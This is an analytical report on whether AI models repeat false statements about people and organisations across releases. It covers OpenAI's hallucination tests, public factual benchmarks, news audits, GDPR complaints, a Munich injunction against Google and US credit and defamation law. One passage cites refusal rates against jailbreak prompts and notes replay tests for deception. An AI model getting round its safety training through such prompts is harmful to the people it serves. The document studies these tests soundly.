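Results also depend on how much a model reasons before answering. OpenAI found that Astra's improvement on flagged conversations was greatest at very low reasoning settings. A model could repeat an error about Keller when it answers quickly but not when it reasons for longer, so each setting needs its own test.

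### What the reproduction measure can and can't show

OpenAI's reproduction measure is an average over many errors. Unless the model answers each conversation many times, the measure can't distinguish a few errors that always recur from many that recur occasionally, and OpenAI doesn't state how many times the model answers each one. Suppose OpenAI has 1,000 flagged errors, all present in the older release, and the new model reproduces 100 of them when it answers each conversation once. Those 100 might appear in every answer and the other 900 in none, or all 1,000 might appear in one answer out of ten. With a threshold of 2%, the persistence rate is 10% in the first case and 100% in the second.

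The choice of conversations probably also makes new models look better than they are, since users flagged these conversations because an earlier model had failed in them. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On one set of biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says low scores are expected for the older models because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. If most of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of advantage on the flagged conversations.

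The July results fit this explanation fairly well. Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 in the flagged conversations but reproduced the flagged errors significantly less often. If "significantly" means a large difference and not just a statistically reliable one, many answers must have lost the flagged error but still contained another. This would be expected if the models were often guessing, since a new model usually guesses something else. The change would help a person whom the old model falsely described as convicted of a crime, unless the new model falsely described them as bankrupt instead.

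Someone in Keller's position can learn almost nothing from these figures. OpenAI doesn't publish results for individual conversations, and even if it did, she might not appear in them. People flag errors they recognise. A user who asks about their own town's history may well notice a mistake, but a bank employee who reads that Keller is a fraudster has no reason to doubt it. Flagged conversations therefore probably include too few damaging claims about strangers, the ones most likely to do harm.

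Removing identifying details could also hide errors about people from the test. The cards don't explain whether OpenAI removes only details about the user or also the names of the people under discussion. If it replaced "Maria Keller" with an invented name, the new model would not associate that name with fraud, and the test would miss an error that remains in the model. In a different test based on user conversations, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI suspected that its removal of identifying details was causing some false alarms.

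The grader's web access also helps less with private people than with public ones. A language model can look up when a treaty was signed, but it won't find Keller's criminal record certificate online. At best it will find no report of a conviction, which doesn't prove that there wasn't one. The reproduction measure is easier because the grader only has to compare the answer with the flagged error, but someone must first have confirmed that the user was right. OpenAI says that users flagged the conversations, but doesn't describe a check on their complaints.

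OpenAI's handling of jailbreaks is closer to the regression testing that error records need. According to its July card, the company reproduces jailbreaks as people report them, tries to stop them and tests again. For Astra, it also reran jailbreaks found in earlier periods of testing. The cards' discussions of hallucinations describe no such routine for false statements that users report.

### The hallucination rate that halved and doubled back

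A single headline number can be even less informative. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its web page listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the rates had changed to 2% and 9.4% by 5:20 that afternoon, then returned to their original values by the next evening.

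OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. It said its corrections were meant to give the best estimate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card gave barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised by late changes, but wanted developers to report any changes to a test when they revised its score.

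The 4.2% probably measures misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, not errors in the flagged conversations or about people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it under alignment as an "internal hallucination benchmark". The same announcement describes a test on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make misleading claims about its capabilities, which roughly matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. A model could stop claiming to have tools it lacks and still invent a criminal conviction for someone.

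### Replaying ordinary conversations

OpenAI also estimates how a new model will behave by replaying past conversations. It takes a sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. Another program then labels the answers for kinds of bad behaviour, including fabricated facts. For its July card, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to replay GPT-5.5 conversations. It judged the overall rate of fabricated facts to be very low, and noted that its labelling program was less precise for this category than for others.

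OpenAI also measures noise by replaying past conversations with the same old model that produced them and comparing its new responses with the originals. In the replays used to look for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, such as deception, the rates differed by a median factor of 1.5, so an apparent change of that size in a rare behaviour may mean little. OpenAI reduces the problem by comparing the new model's replays with the old model's replays, so that the same distortions affect both.

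Sampling ordinary conversations is unlikely to turn up a known error about one private person. If 50 people a month ask about Keller and the service handles billions of conversations a month, a random sample of 100,000 will almost certainly include none of their questions.

### PersonQA

OpenAI once published results from PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about individuals with answers taken from publicly available facts. The test became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI's system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini showed both doing worse on it than the older o1.

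| Model | Right | Wrong ("hallucination rate") | Neither | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that both of OpenAI's rates are shares of all the questions. According to Candid.Technology, OpenAI said that o3 got more claims right and more wrong because it made more claims than the other models, and that "more research is needed" to understand the result. The table suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because the newer models answered more of the questions but a larger share of their answers were wrong. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models hold less knowledge.

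Progress from one release to the next is therefore not guaranteed, even within one company. Because the figures are averages, they don't show how many of o3's errors were new. o3 could have made new errors on anywhere from 17% to 33% of the questions.

OpenAI still used PersonQA in August 2025 for its downloadable gpt-oss models, the larger of which had a hallucination rate of 49%. The hallucination results in the 2026 cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra come from other tests, mainly the flagged conversations. These are closer to what users experience, but the change makes tracking harder because PersonQA's questions were about named people and could be repeated unchanged.

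### General tests of factual knowledge

Several larger tests ask short questions with one correct answer. OpenAI released the best known, SimpleQA, in 2024. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and a grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38% right. The question writers looked for questions that OpenAI's models of the time got wrong, so those models were at a disadvantage.

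Google DeepMind later removed duplicates and faulty items from SimpleQA to make the 1,000-question SimpleQA Verified. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% on it in November 2025. The following month, Google DeepMind introduced the FACTS Benchmark Suite, which combines tests of what a model knows, how well it uses search, how accurately it describes images and whether it sticks to a document it has been given. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score at launch, 69%.

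AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. A model that gets 45% right and 50% wrong scores −5, while one that gets 30% right, 10% wrong and declines the rest scores 20. The first model would rank higher on a test that counts only right answers. When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero.

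The second model would also be much safer for people it has little information about. But the wrong answers in these tests are rarely damaging. For example, if a model names the wrong winner of an engineering award, neither the real winner nor the person named is likely to sue.

SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, unlike those of OpenAI's internal tests, so anyone with access to two releases can ask both the same questions and see which wrong answers persist. Li did something similar with questions about rare facts. But public answers can get into the training text. A model may then learn who won the award from the test itself, which would raise its score without similarly improving its answers about people the test leaves out.

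### Audits of false claims and news answers

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, comes closest among outside testers to keeping error records. It maintains a database of false claims circulating online and regularly tests ten chatbots on ten of them. Its staff write three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, one that assumes the claim is true, and one of the kind a propagandist might write. Each chatbot gives 30 answers per round. Some of the claims concern named people, such as the false claim in the August 2025 round that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

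In that round, the chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of prompts, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero. Among the prompts they answered, the rate of false claims rose from 26% to 35%, so about half of the overall increase came from chatbots answering prompts they would once have declined. Changes in how often a model declines can also make an error about Keller disappear in one release and return in the next.

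The samples are small for judging any one chatbot. In August 2025, Claude repeated a false claim in 3 of its 30 answers, or 10%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%, and three prompts about one claim are less informative than three about separate claims. A third of the prompts also imitate people who are trying to spread the falsehood, so the rates don't describe what ordinary users see. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its data to AI companies.

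NewsGuard chooses new claims for each round to keep up with the news, so the rise from 18% to 35% doesn't mean that old falsehoods survived. NewsGuard could measure whether falsehoods persist by testing current models on the ten claims from an old round. Many of those claims would have been publicly debunked by then, so most would probably disappear, and any that remained would be worth investigating.

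The studies by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union rely on journalists instead of a database. In the 2025 study, journalists from 22 public-service broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

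The headline figure is a poor measure of false statements, because an answer can be entirely true and still cite the wrong page. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because AI assistants compete with them for readers. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which most users wouldn't do. But professional journalists are probably better than a language model at noticing a misattributed quotation or a misleading summary.

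The BBC's two rounds show that an organisation can repeat its own study within months, but news questions are hard to reuse because they go out of date. In a future round, testers could keep a few questions that stay relevant, such as who holds a particular office, and ask them again whenever an assistant gets a new model.

### How the tests compare

| Test | About named people or organisations? | Same items for each release? | Results for each item? |
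|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flagged conversations | Unclear, since OpenAI removes identifying details | Within one comparison, but not clearly from card to card | No |
| PersonQA | Yes | Apparently, while OpenAI used it | No |
| SimpleQA | Many questions are | Yes | Usually only averages, but anyone can rerun the questions |
| FACTS | Some questions are | Yes, within one version | Usually only averages |
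| AA-Omniscience | Some questions are | Yes, within one version | Usually only averages |
| NewsGuard's audits | Often | No, the claims change | Selected examples |
| BBC and EBU studies | Often | Questions change with the news | Selected examples |

None of these tests provides all three things someone in Keller's position would need. OpenAI's reproduction measure is the only one in the table designed to check whether a model repeats a specific error that a user reported, and OpenAI publishes it as a total. The hallucination results in its cards from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra give no persistence rate for errors about people or organisations. Other developers may run similar tests, and OpenAI may keep more detailed results than it publishes.

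OpenAI already compares releases item by item when testing for unsafe answers. According to its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, it used McNemar's test, a statistical test that pairs each prompt's result in the old model with its result in the new one. The test checks whether more prompts went from pass to fail than from fail to pass. In the invented example of 200 error records, it would compare the 90 errors that disappeared with the four that returned.

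A developer that pairs its results this way can also count the errors present in both releases. If OpenAI did this for flagged conversations, with enough answers per conversation to tell a rare error from an absent one, it could publish, without naming anyone, how many reported errors persisted, disappeared and returned. It could also give a separate total for errors that accuse private people of crimes, since an overall rate would hide them. Keller would still need to ask the company for her own result.

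## Legal duties to correct an error and keep it from returning

The law can require a developer whose model has made a false statement about someone to correct the statement, to stop repeating it, and to keep it from coming back. A developer meets the duty to correct by fixing the statement once. The duty to stop repeating it is ongoing, and the developer breaches it if the statement appears again. The duty to prevent its return requires precautions, such as testing each new release, whether or not the statement reappears.

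In 2025 a Google AI summary described a newspaper illustrator as the alleged murderer of Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who went missing in 1970. The illustrator had only drawn a picture for a Sydney newspaper's story about the case. Google quickly corrected the error, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). That would satisfy a duty to correct, but the newspaper story presumably still shows the illustrator's name close to the victim's, so a later model could make the same mistake.

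EU data protection law imposes a duty to correct errors, and that duty may be ongoing. German courts can order a company to stop repeating a statement. The clearest duty to keep an error from returning is in US credit reporting law, which was written for credit files, not chatbots.

### Accuracy and rectification in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) requires the personal data an organisation uses to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account how it uses the data. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. If a chatbot says a nurse was convicted but omits that an appeal court quashed the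 conviction, the nurse could rely on Article 16 to have the information corrected or completed.

Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to tell a person what it has done about their request, and can take two more if the case is complex. In the invented record 0417, Maria Keller complained on 30 January and the developer released its repair on 10 March. The developer would have had to tell her by the end of February that it needed longer.

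A task force of European regulators that examined ChatGPT concluded in 2024 that OpenAI's warnings to users about possible errors were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

The GDPR has no specific rule about corrected data that reappear. Article 5 applies for as long as an organisation uses the data, so a developer whose new release repeats a corrected claim has arguably breached the article again. Its requirement to take "every reasonable step" could then include checking new releases for errors the developer already knows about. This reading is plausible but untested in the two best-known complaints about ChatGPT's false statements, which are both still open.

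### The wrong birth date

The Austrian privacy group noyb filed the earlier complaint with Austria's data protection authority on 29 April 2024. The group described the complainant only as a public figure, but its founder, Max Schrems, told Fortune that the complaint was about him (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for Schrems instead of replying that it didn't have the information.

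OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said it could filter its answers to prompts containing Schrems's name, but only by blocking all information about him. That would be a poor remedy for a public figure.

A right to correction is hard to apply here because a model often guesses a birthday it hasn't learned, so there may have been no stored date for OpenAI to correct. OpenAI could still have tried to train the model to decline the question, which would have ended the false answers without teaching the model anything about Schrems. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held about him or where the data came from, which made it harder to tell a guess from a copied mistake.

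noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024 and decided in September that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. By January 2025 the case had reached a complaint-handling unit at the Data Protection Commission in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU office. noyb's list of AI cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026, nearly two and a half years after noyb filed it. Any order to correct ChatGPT would now apply to models that did not exist when Schrems complained.

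### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, notes that some details were true. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and their age gap is close to the one in the story.

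These details suggest that the model had learned something about Holmen, though they don't prove it. Trondheim would be a likely guess for a Norwegian name because it is one of Norway's largest cities, but three sons would be harder to get right by chance.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and, according to noyb, received a standard reply. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). noyb accepts that ChatGPT now searches the web and may therefore be less likely to repeat the story. But it argues that the false data may remain in the model after the update, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025).

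noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it gives accurate answers about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of Holmen's data, for OpenAI to notify everyone who had received the output, and for a fine. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to TechCrunch's *Norway*.

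Testing the current model with search switched off could settle part of the argument. If the model still produces the false story, search has only hidden the error. Even the fine-tuning that noyb requested might not carry over to the next model.

The Irish regulator has since taken over this case too. noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing.

### Whether a model contains personal data

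noyb's argument about Holmen depends partly on whether a model's weights can contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. On that view, people can enforce their rights over what goes into an AI product and what comes out of it, but not over the model itself. Holmen could demand that ChatGPT stop calling him a murderer, but OpenAI could comply with a filter or web search and leave the weights alone.

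In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in an opinion the Irish regulator had requested. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must be very unlikely to reveal personal data from its training text, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions.

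The Board's test suits memorised facts better than invented ones. A model that learned the fraud claim about Keller from a false article can reveal personal data from its training text. If the model guessed her role in the trial, the claim was never in that text. The answer she receives may be personal data either way. Jansen writes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published by a privacy professionals' association in October 2026, that this depends on whether the invented statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen, which gave a city, a month and a prison sentence, appeared factual.

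OpenAI has described a practical obstacle to correcting training text. A person in the Netherlands had asked it for a copy of all the personal data used to train its models. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), the company replied that its training data do not link information to particular identities and have no index of people. OpenAI could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but could not find every passage about someone. It searched for the person's email address and found nothing.

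OpenAI also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. This is useful evidence that a company can carry a commitment from one model to the next. But filtering by Keller's email address would miss an article that calls her a fraudster and gives only her name, while filtering by her name would also remove reports that she was an expert witness and articles about the novelist Maria Keller. The Irish regulator closed the case when the person did not reply to its last letter, so it never ruled on whether the promise was enough.

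European regulators have settled few of these questions. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, only Italy's regulator had published a final decision on whether ChatGPT broke the GDPR in the months after its launch. OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and the court decided the case on the first ground, that Italy lacked jurisdiction. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that this left the other nine grounds unanswered.

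The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports the findings of its investigation with three provincial regulators into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had tested the models' accuracy on subjects such as maths and history, but had not assessed the general accuracy of their output about individuals. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators found that OpenAI had not met the accuracy requirements in their laws, though British Columbia's narrower law limited its finding to certain uses of the output. All four regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to see, correct and delete their data.

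The Canadian findings treat the lack of tests about individuals as relevant to whether a company took reasonable steps. A developer with error records and results for each release could answer that criticism better than one with only a general accuracy score. The findings don't require a persistence rate, however, and the inquiry did not assess later models.

### The Munich order to stop repeating a claim

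Organisations can't rely on the GDPR, because it protects only people. When a false claim that they ran scams appeared in Google's AI Overviews, two related Munich publishing companies relied instead on German civil law, which protects a business's reputation. Their case, LG München I (2026), provides an unusually exact record of the claim before and after Google was notified.

| Date (2026) | Event |
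|---|---|
| 20 January | A search for the publisher's shop, Verlagshaus24, with the German word for "scam" brings up an overview confirming that it is known for dubious business practices. |
| 26 January | A second search brings up a similar overview. |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers send Google a letter and an email. Google replies that it can't process complaints sent to that email address, and the lawyers resubmit the complaint through its online form. |
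| 10 February | Another search brings up an overview that is similar in its main points. |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information. |
| Before the judgment | The search brings up a different text, which warns readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. |
| 28 May | The court issues an injunction, an order that bans Google from repeating most of the claims. |

Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to the publisher's name. The overviews linked the publishers to unrelated companies, much as Bing had combined the two Battles. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning about another company, which did not mention the publishers.

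Google argued that it was only showing other people's information, so it was liable only if it failed to act after being told of an obvious violation. German courts have long treated search engines this way. The court disagreed and treated the overviews as Google's own statements, because they were newly worded answers with their own headings and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It added that the publishers could not have sued the owners of those pages, who had never made the accusations.

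Google also argued that the complaint had not shown an obvious violation, because Google couldn't know whether the publishers had ties to the other companies. The judges replied that Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages without contacting anyone, and had not done so even after the complaint. They did not decide whether a duty to check begins only with notice, because the publishers had given notice. The links did not excuse Google either, though users could have followed them and discovered the mistake. The court compared these users with people who read only a newspaper's front page, and held that a company is liable for a complete statement even if further reading would disprove it.

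Google's last argument, the most relevant one for tracking, was that a machine-learning update had removed the disputed text, so there was no longer any risk of repetition. The court accepted that the text was not appearing "at least at present" but found that the risk remained. Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims, and by Google's own account nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce them again.

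By this reasoning, an error's absence from a product does not show that the developer has fixed it. The fraud claim about Keller appeared in none of 300 answers from Model 1.1, but a court that followed the Munich court would probably still have seen a risk of repetition. The claim returned in Model 2.0, which would have confirmed that risk.

The undertaking is harder for a developer to sign than for a newspaper, because a newspaper decides what it prints. Even if none of 300 test answers contains the claim, a model may still make it almost 1% of the time. If 50 people a month ask about Keller, the model could give a false answer about every two months, and each one might lead to a penalty. The developer's 2% threshold for counting errors would not protect it, because the court's order allows no such margin.

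The injunction, which is not limited to Germany, carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or up to six months' detention of Google's managers. German courts impose these penalties only if the company was at fault, so a developer that had tested each release for the banned claims would probably have a better defence than one that had never checked. The order bans the claims as they appeared in AI Overviews. Rewording them would not avoid the ban, because under German doctrine a ban also covers statements with the same core. It is less clear whether the order would cover the same claims in a separate chatbot.

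The publishers won only part of their case. Because most of the factual claims were damaging, Google had to show that they were true, and unverified customer reviews were not enough. But one claim, that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, was not damaging enough in the court's view, so they had to disprove it and did not. The court also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw but that neither overview had stated. Both results are reasons to keep evidence against each claim in an error record, not just evidence that an answer was unfair as a whole.

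The judgment is preliminary. Foo (2026) reports in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* that Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it would appeal. There appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual, so a higher court may well examine the theory rather than the falsehood.

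Other German decisions give limited guidance. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes a September 2025 ruling in which a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could in principle be unlawful, but found that the disputed one was not false. In LG Berlin II (2026), decided on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court refused a perfume company an injunction over AI-generated content about imitation scents. The case concerned trade marks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly contradict the Munich judgment.

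### Deleted items in US credit files

US credit reporting law directly addresses errors that return. Credit reporting agencies collect information about people's debts and payments from banks and other companies, known as furnishers, and sell reports to lenders, insurers and employers. Furnishers usually send new data every month, so a false debt that an agency deletes in March can arrive again in April.

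Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an agency must generally investigate a disputed item within 30 days. If the item proves inaccurate or incomplete, or the agency can't verify it, the agency must delete or correct it and tell the furnisher. Section 1681i(a)(5) of title 15 of the US Code then restricts the item's return in three ways:

- **Certification.** The agency may not put a deleted item back unless the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate.
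- **Notice.** If the item goes back in, the agency must tell the consumer in writing within five business days. It must also identify the furnisher involved and explain that the consumer can add a statement disputing the item.
- **Procedures.** The agency must maintain reasonable procedures to prevent deleted items from reappearing in the person's file or in reports about them, unless a furnisher has certified them.

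The agency must have procedures in place before anything goes wrong. It does not have to guarantee that a deleted item will never return, but an agency that could not recognise a deleted debt in the next month's data would struggle to argue that its procedures were reasonable.

For its 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce the Act, had 1,001 consumers check their credit reports from the three national agencies with expert help. About 26% found and disputed at least one potentially important error, and 21% had at least one report changed as a result. Credit scores changed for 13%, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC surveyed 121 consumers whose earlier disputes had not been fully resolved, and 84 still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong.

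None of those figures is a recurrence rate. To calculate one, researchers need to list the items agencies deleted, obtain the same people's reports again months later, and count the items that returned. This is easier than testing a model, because a single check of a credit report shows whether a debt is listed.

### How far the credit rule could apply to a model

The Act doesn't clearly cover ordinary chatbot answers. It applies to businesses that assemble or evaluate information about consumers to supply reports for purposes such as lending, insurance and employment. A company that sold AI-written profiles of job applicants might qualify, but a general chatbot that answers a question about Keller probably would not. A legislature could still adopt the same rule for AI models, though some parts of it would work better than others.

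A duty to delete is hard to apply to AI models, because a developer can't remove a sentence about Keller from the weights the way an agency can remove a debt from a file and check that it has gone. Reinsertion is also hard to identify, because no employee decides to put the fraud claim back into Model 2.0.

An error record partly solves this problem by giving the developer a separate entry for the claim, which the model lacks. The developer can treat the core claim as deleted when the error becomes absent, and as reinserted when a later release produces the claim at a rate above the threshold. A law would have to set that threshold or require developers to justify theirs. Otherwise a developer could choose 10%, and the error would count as absent in Model 2.0, where its rate is 9%.

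Certification works only when a claim has a source. If an AI product repeats a false web page, the developer could refuse to rely on that page for the claim until its publisher supplied evidence. If the model guessed, there is no furnisher to certify the claim. Certification is also useful when a correction goes out of date. If a court convicted Keller of fraud in 2028, a stored note that she has no convictions would be false. Someone should have to check a court record before the developer retires the note, just as a furnisher has to certify a debt before it goes back into a file.

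Giving notice would be fairly simple. The developer found the fraud claim in Model 2.0 on 4 September 2026, a Friday. If it released the model anyway, a five-day rule would have required it to write to Keller by about 11 September. She could then have warned her bank or a client before they read the claim. But the developer would have to keep her contact details for years, so it should notify her only if she wants it to.

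The requirement for reasonable procedures would transfer best, because it concerns what a company does rather than what its product contains. A developer could meet it by testing every record before each release, repeating the tests with search off, and delaying the release or adding a stored correction when a serious error returns. A large developer could need to check more than a million answers per release, but small ones would presumably have fewer records to test.

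The rule could do harm if it penalised developers for every false answer. Their easiest protection would then be to refuse all questions about anyone who had ever complained, which would also stop true answers, as ChatGPT's name blocks did. A requirement for reasonable procedures should therefore take into account the true answers that are lost as well as the false ones that are given.

A law copied closely from the credit rule would also leave organisations such as the Munich publishers unprotected, because the Act, like the GDPR, protects only individuals. A company can lose customers over a false claim, and errors about organisations are as easy to record and test for as errors about people, so a rule for AI developers should cover both.

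## Does keeping a record of errors raise or lower a developer's legal risk?

A developer can hardly keep a false claim from returning unless it has a record of the claim. But few laws explicitly require such a record, and a cautious lawyer might advise against keeping one, for these reasons:

1. A developer that knows a statement is false faces more liability if its product repeats it.
2. An error record proves that the developer knew.
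3. Without the record, an injured person could prove less about what the developer knew.
4. The developer therefore does better not to keep one.

This argument matters most in the US, where liability for defamation usually depends on what the publisher knew or should have known. It has some force for errors a developer finds through its own tests, but is much weaker for errors people have reported in writing, such as the fraud claim about Maria Keller.

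### Whose knowledge counts

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation and is made to at least one other person. In the US, the person suing must also prove fault. Private people and businesses usually have to prove only negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable one would have. Public figures have to prove actual malice, which doesn't require ill will but means that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Adams (2026) notes in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that the evidence for actual malice must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

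A US law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users write, even after someone has complained. Volokh argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that the law doesn't cover text a company's own AI generates. If he is right, an AI developer can't safely ignore a complaint the way a website can.

The relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). A company knows things only through its staff, so a public figure suing it must trace that knowledge to the people responsible for the publication. The Supreme Court set this rule in 1964 in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which concerned an advertisement containing several errors. The newspaper's files held news stories that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court ruled that this did not prove actual malice, because nobody had shown that the staff responsible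 for the advertisement knew it was false.

That ruling seems to help a developer that has received complaints but not read them. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because no employee approves an answer before a user sees it. The people responsible might be the engineers who repair errors, the manager who approves a release, or the staff who maintain the filters. In Starbuck's case, Google objected that his letters had reached only its legal department. Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the AI's output, and deferred the question until both sides had gathered evidence.

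An error record makes it much easier to trace who knew about an error and when. Record 0417 shows that an employee checked Keller's certificate on 5 February 2026 and that a tester found the fraud claim in Model 2.0 on 4 September. If a manager saw that result and released the model anyway, Keller's lawyer would have a name and a date to cite. A record can therefore prove knowledge, and a developer that records an error and then ignores it may be worse off than one that never looked.

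### A developer without warning, and one with it

OpenAI had received no warning before the radio host Mark Walters sued it over ChatGPT's false claim that he had embezzled money. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for the company without a trial. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, Walters lost on three separate grounds. The only known reader, Fred Riehl, had not believed the claim and found within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters admitted that it had not harmed him. He also failed to prove either negligence or actual malice.

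Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it was. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. On actual malice, according to a passage that Adams quotes, Walters had nothing to show that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that ChatGPT's answer to Riehl would probably be false. Although OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, it didn't know about this case.

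OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped its defence, partly because Walters did not challenge the company's expert, who called them industry-leading. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says it also used these efforts to rebut the claim of negligence. AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the ruling therefore encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors. But these efforts targeted errors in general, and they would probably count for less if the developer had ignored a report of the specific error in dispute. Quinn Emanuel also considers the decision reassuring for developers but narrow.

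According to Eric Goldman's blog, judging developers by the standards of their industry is a problem because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets those standards. A developer that didn't test every release for known errors would look careless if the leading developers did, but not while none of them does. Each therefore has a reason not to be the first to start.

James Keene sued Google over AI Overviews that allegedly said he had been sentenced to life in prison. According to his amended complaint, Google did receive warnings. The table follows Bot Mutiny's account of that complaint, and no court has tested the allegations.

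| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 24–30 May 2025 | Overviews state that Keene is serving a life sentence, and later that it is for murdering three women |
| 27 and 31 May 2025 | Keene complains to Google |
| After 27 June 2025 | Keene complains again |
| Date not given | Google privately apologises for "an unknown error" by its AI platform |
| 15 June 2026 | An Overview states that Keene is serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina |
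| 8 July 2026 | An Overview calls Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September 2026 | An Overview calls Keene a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
| 28 September 2026 | An Overview gives Keene a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

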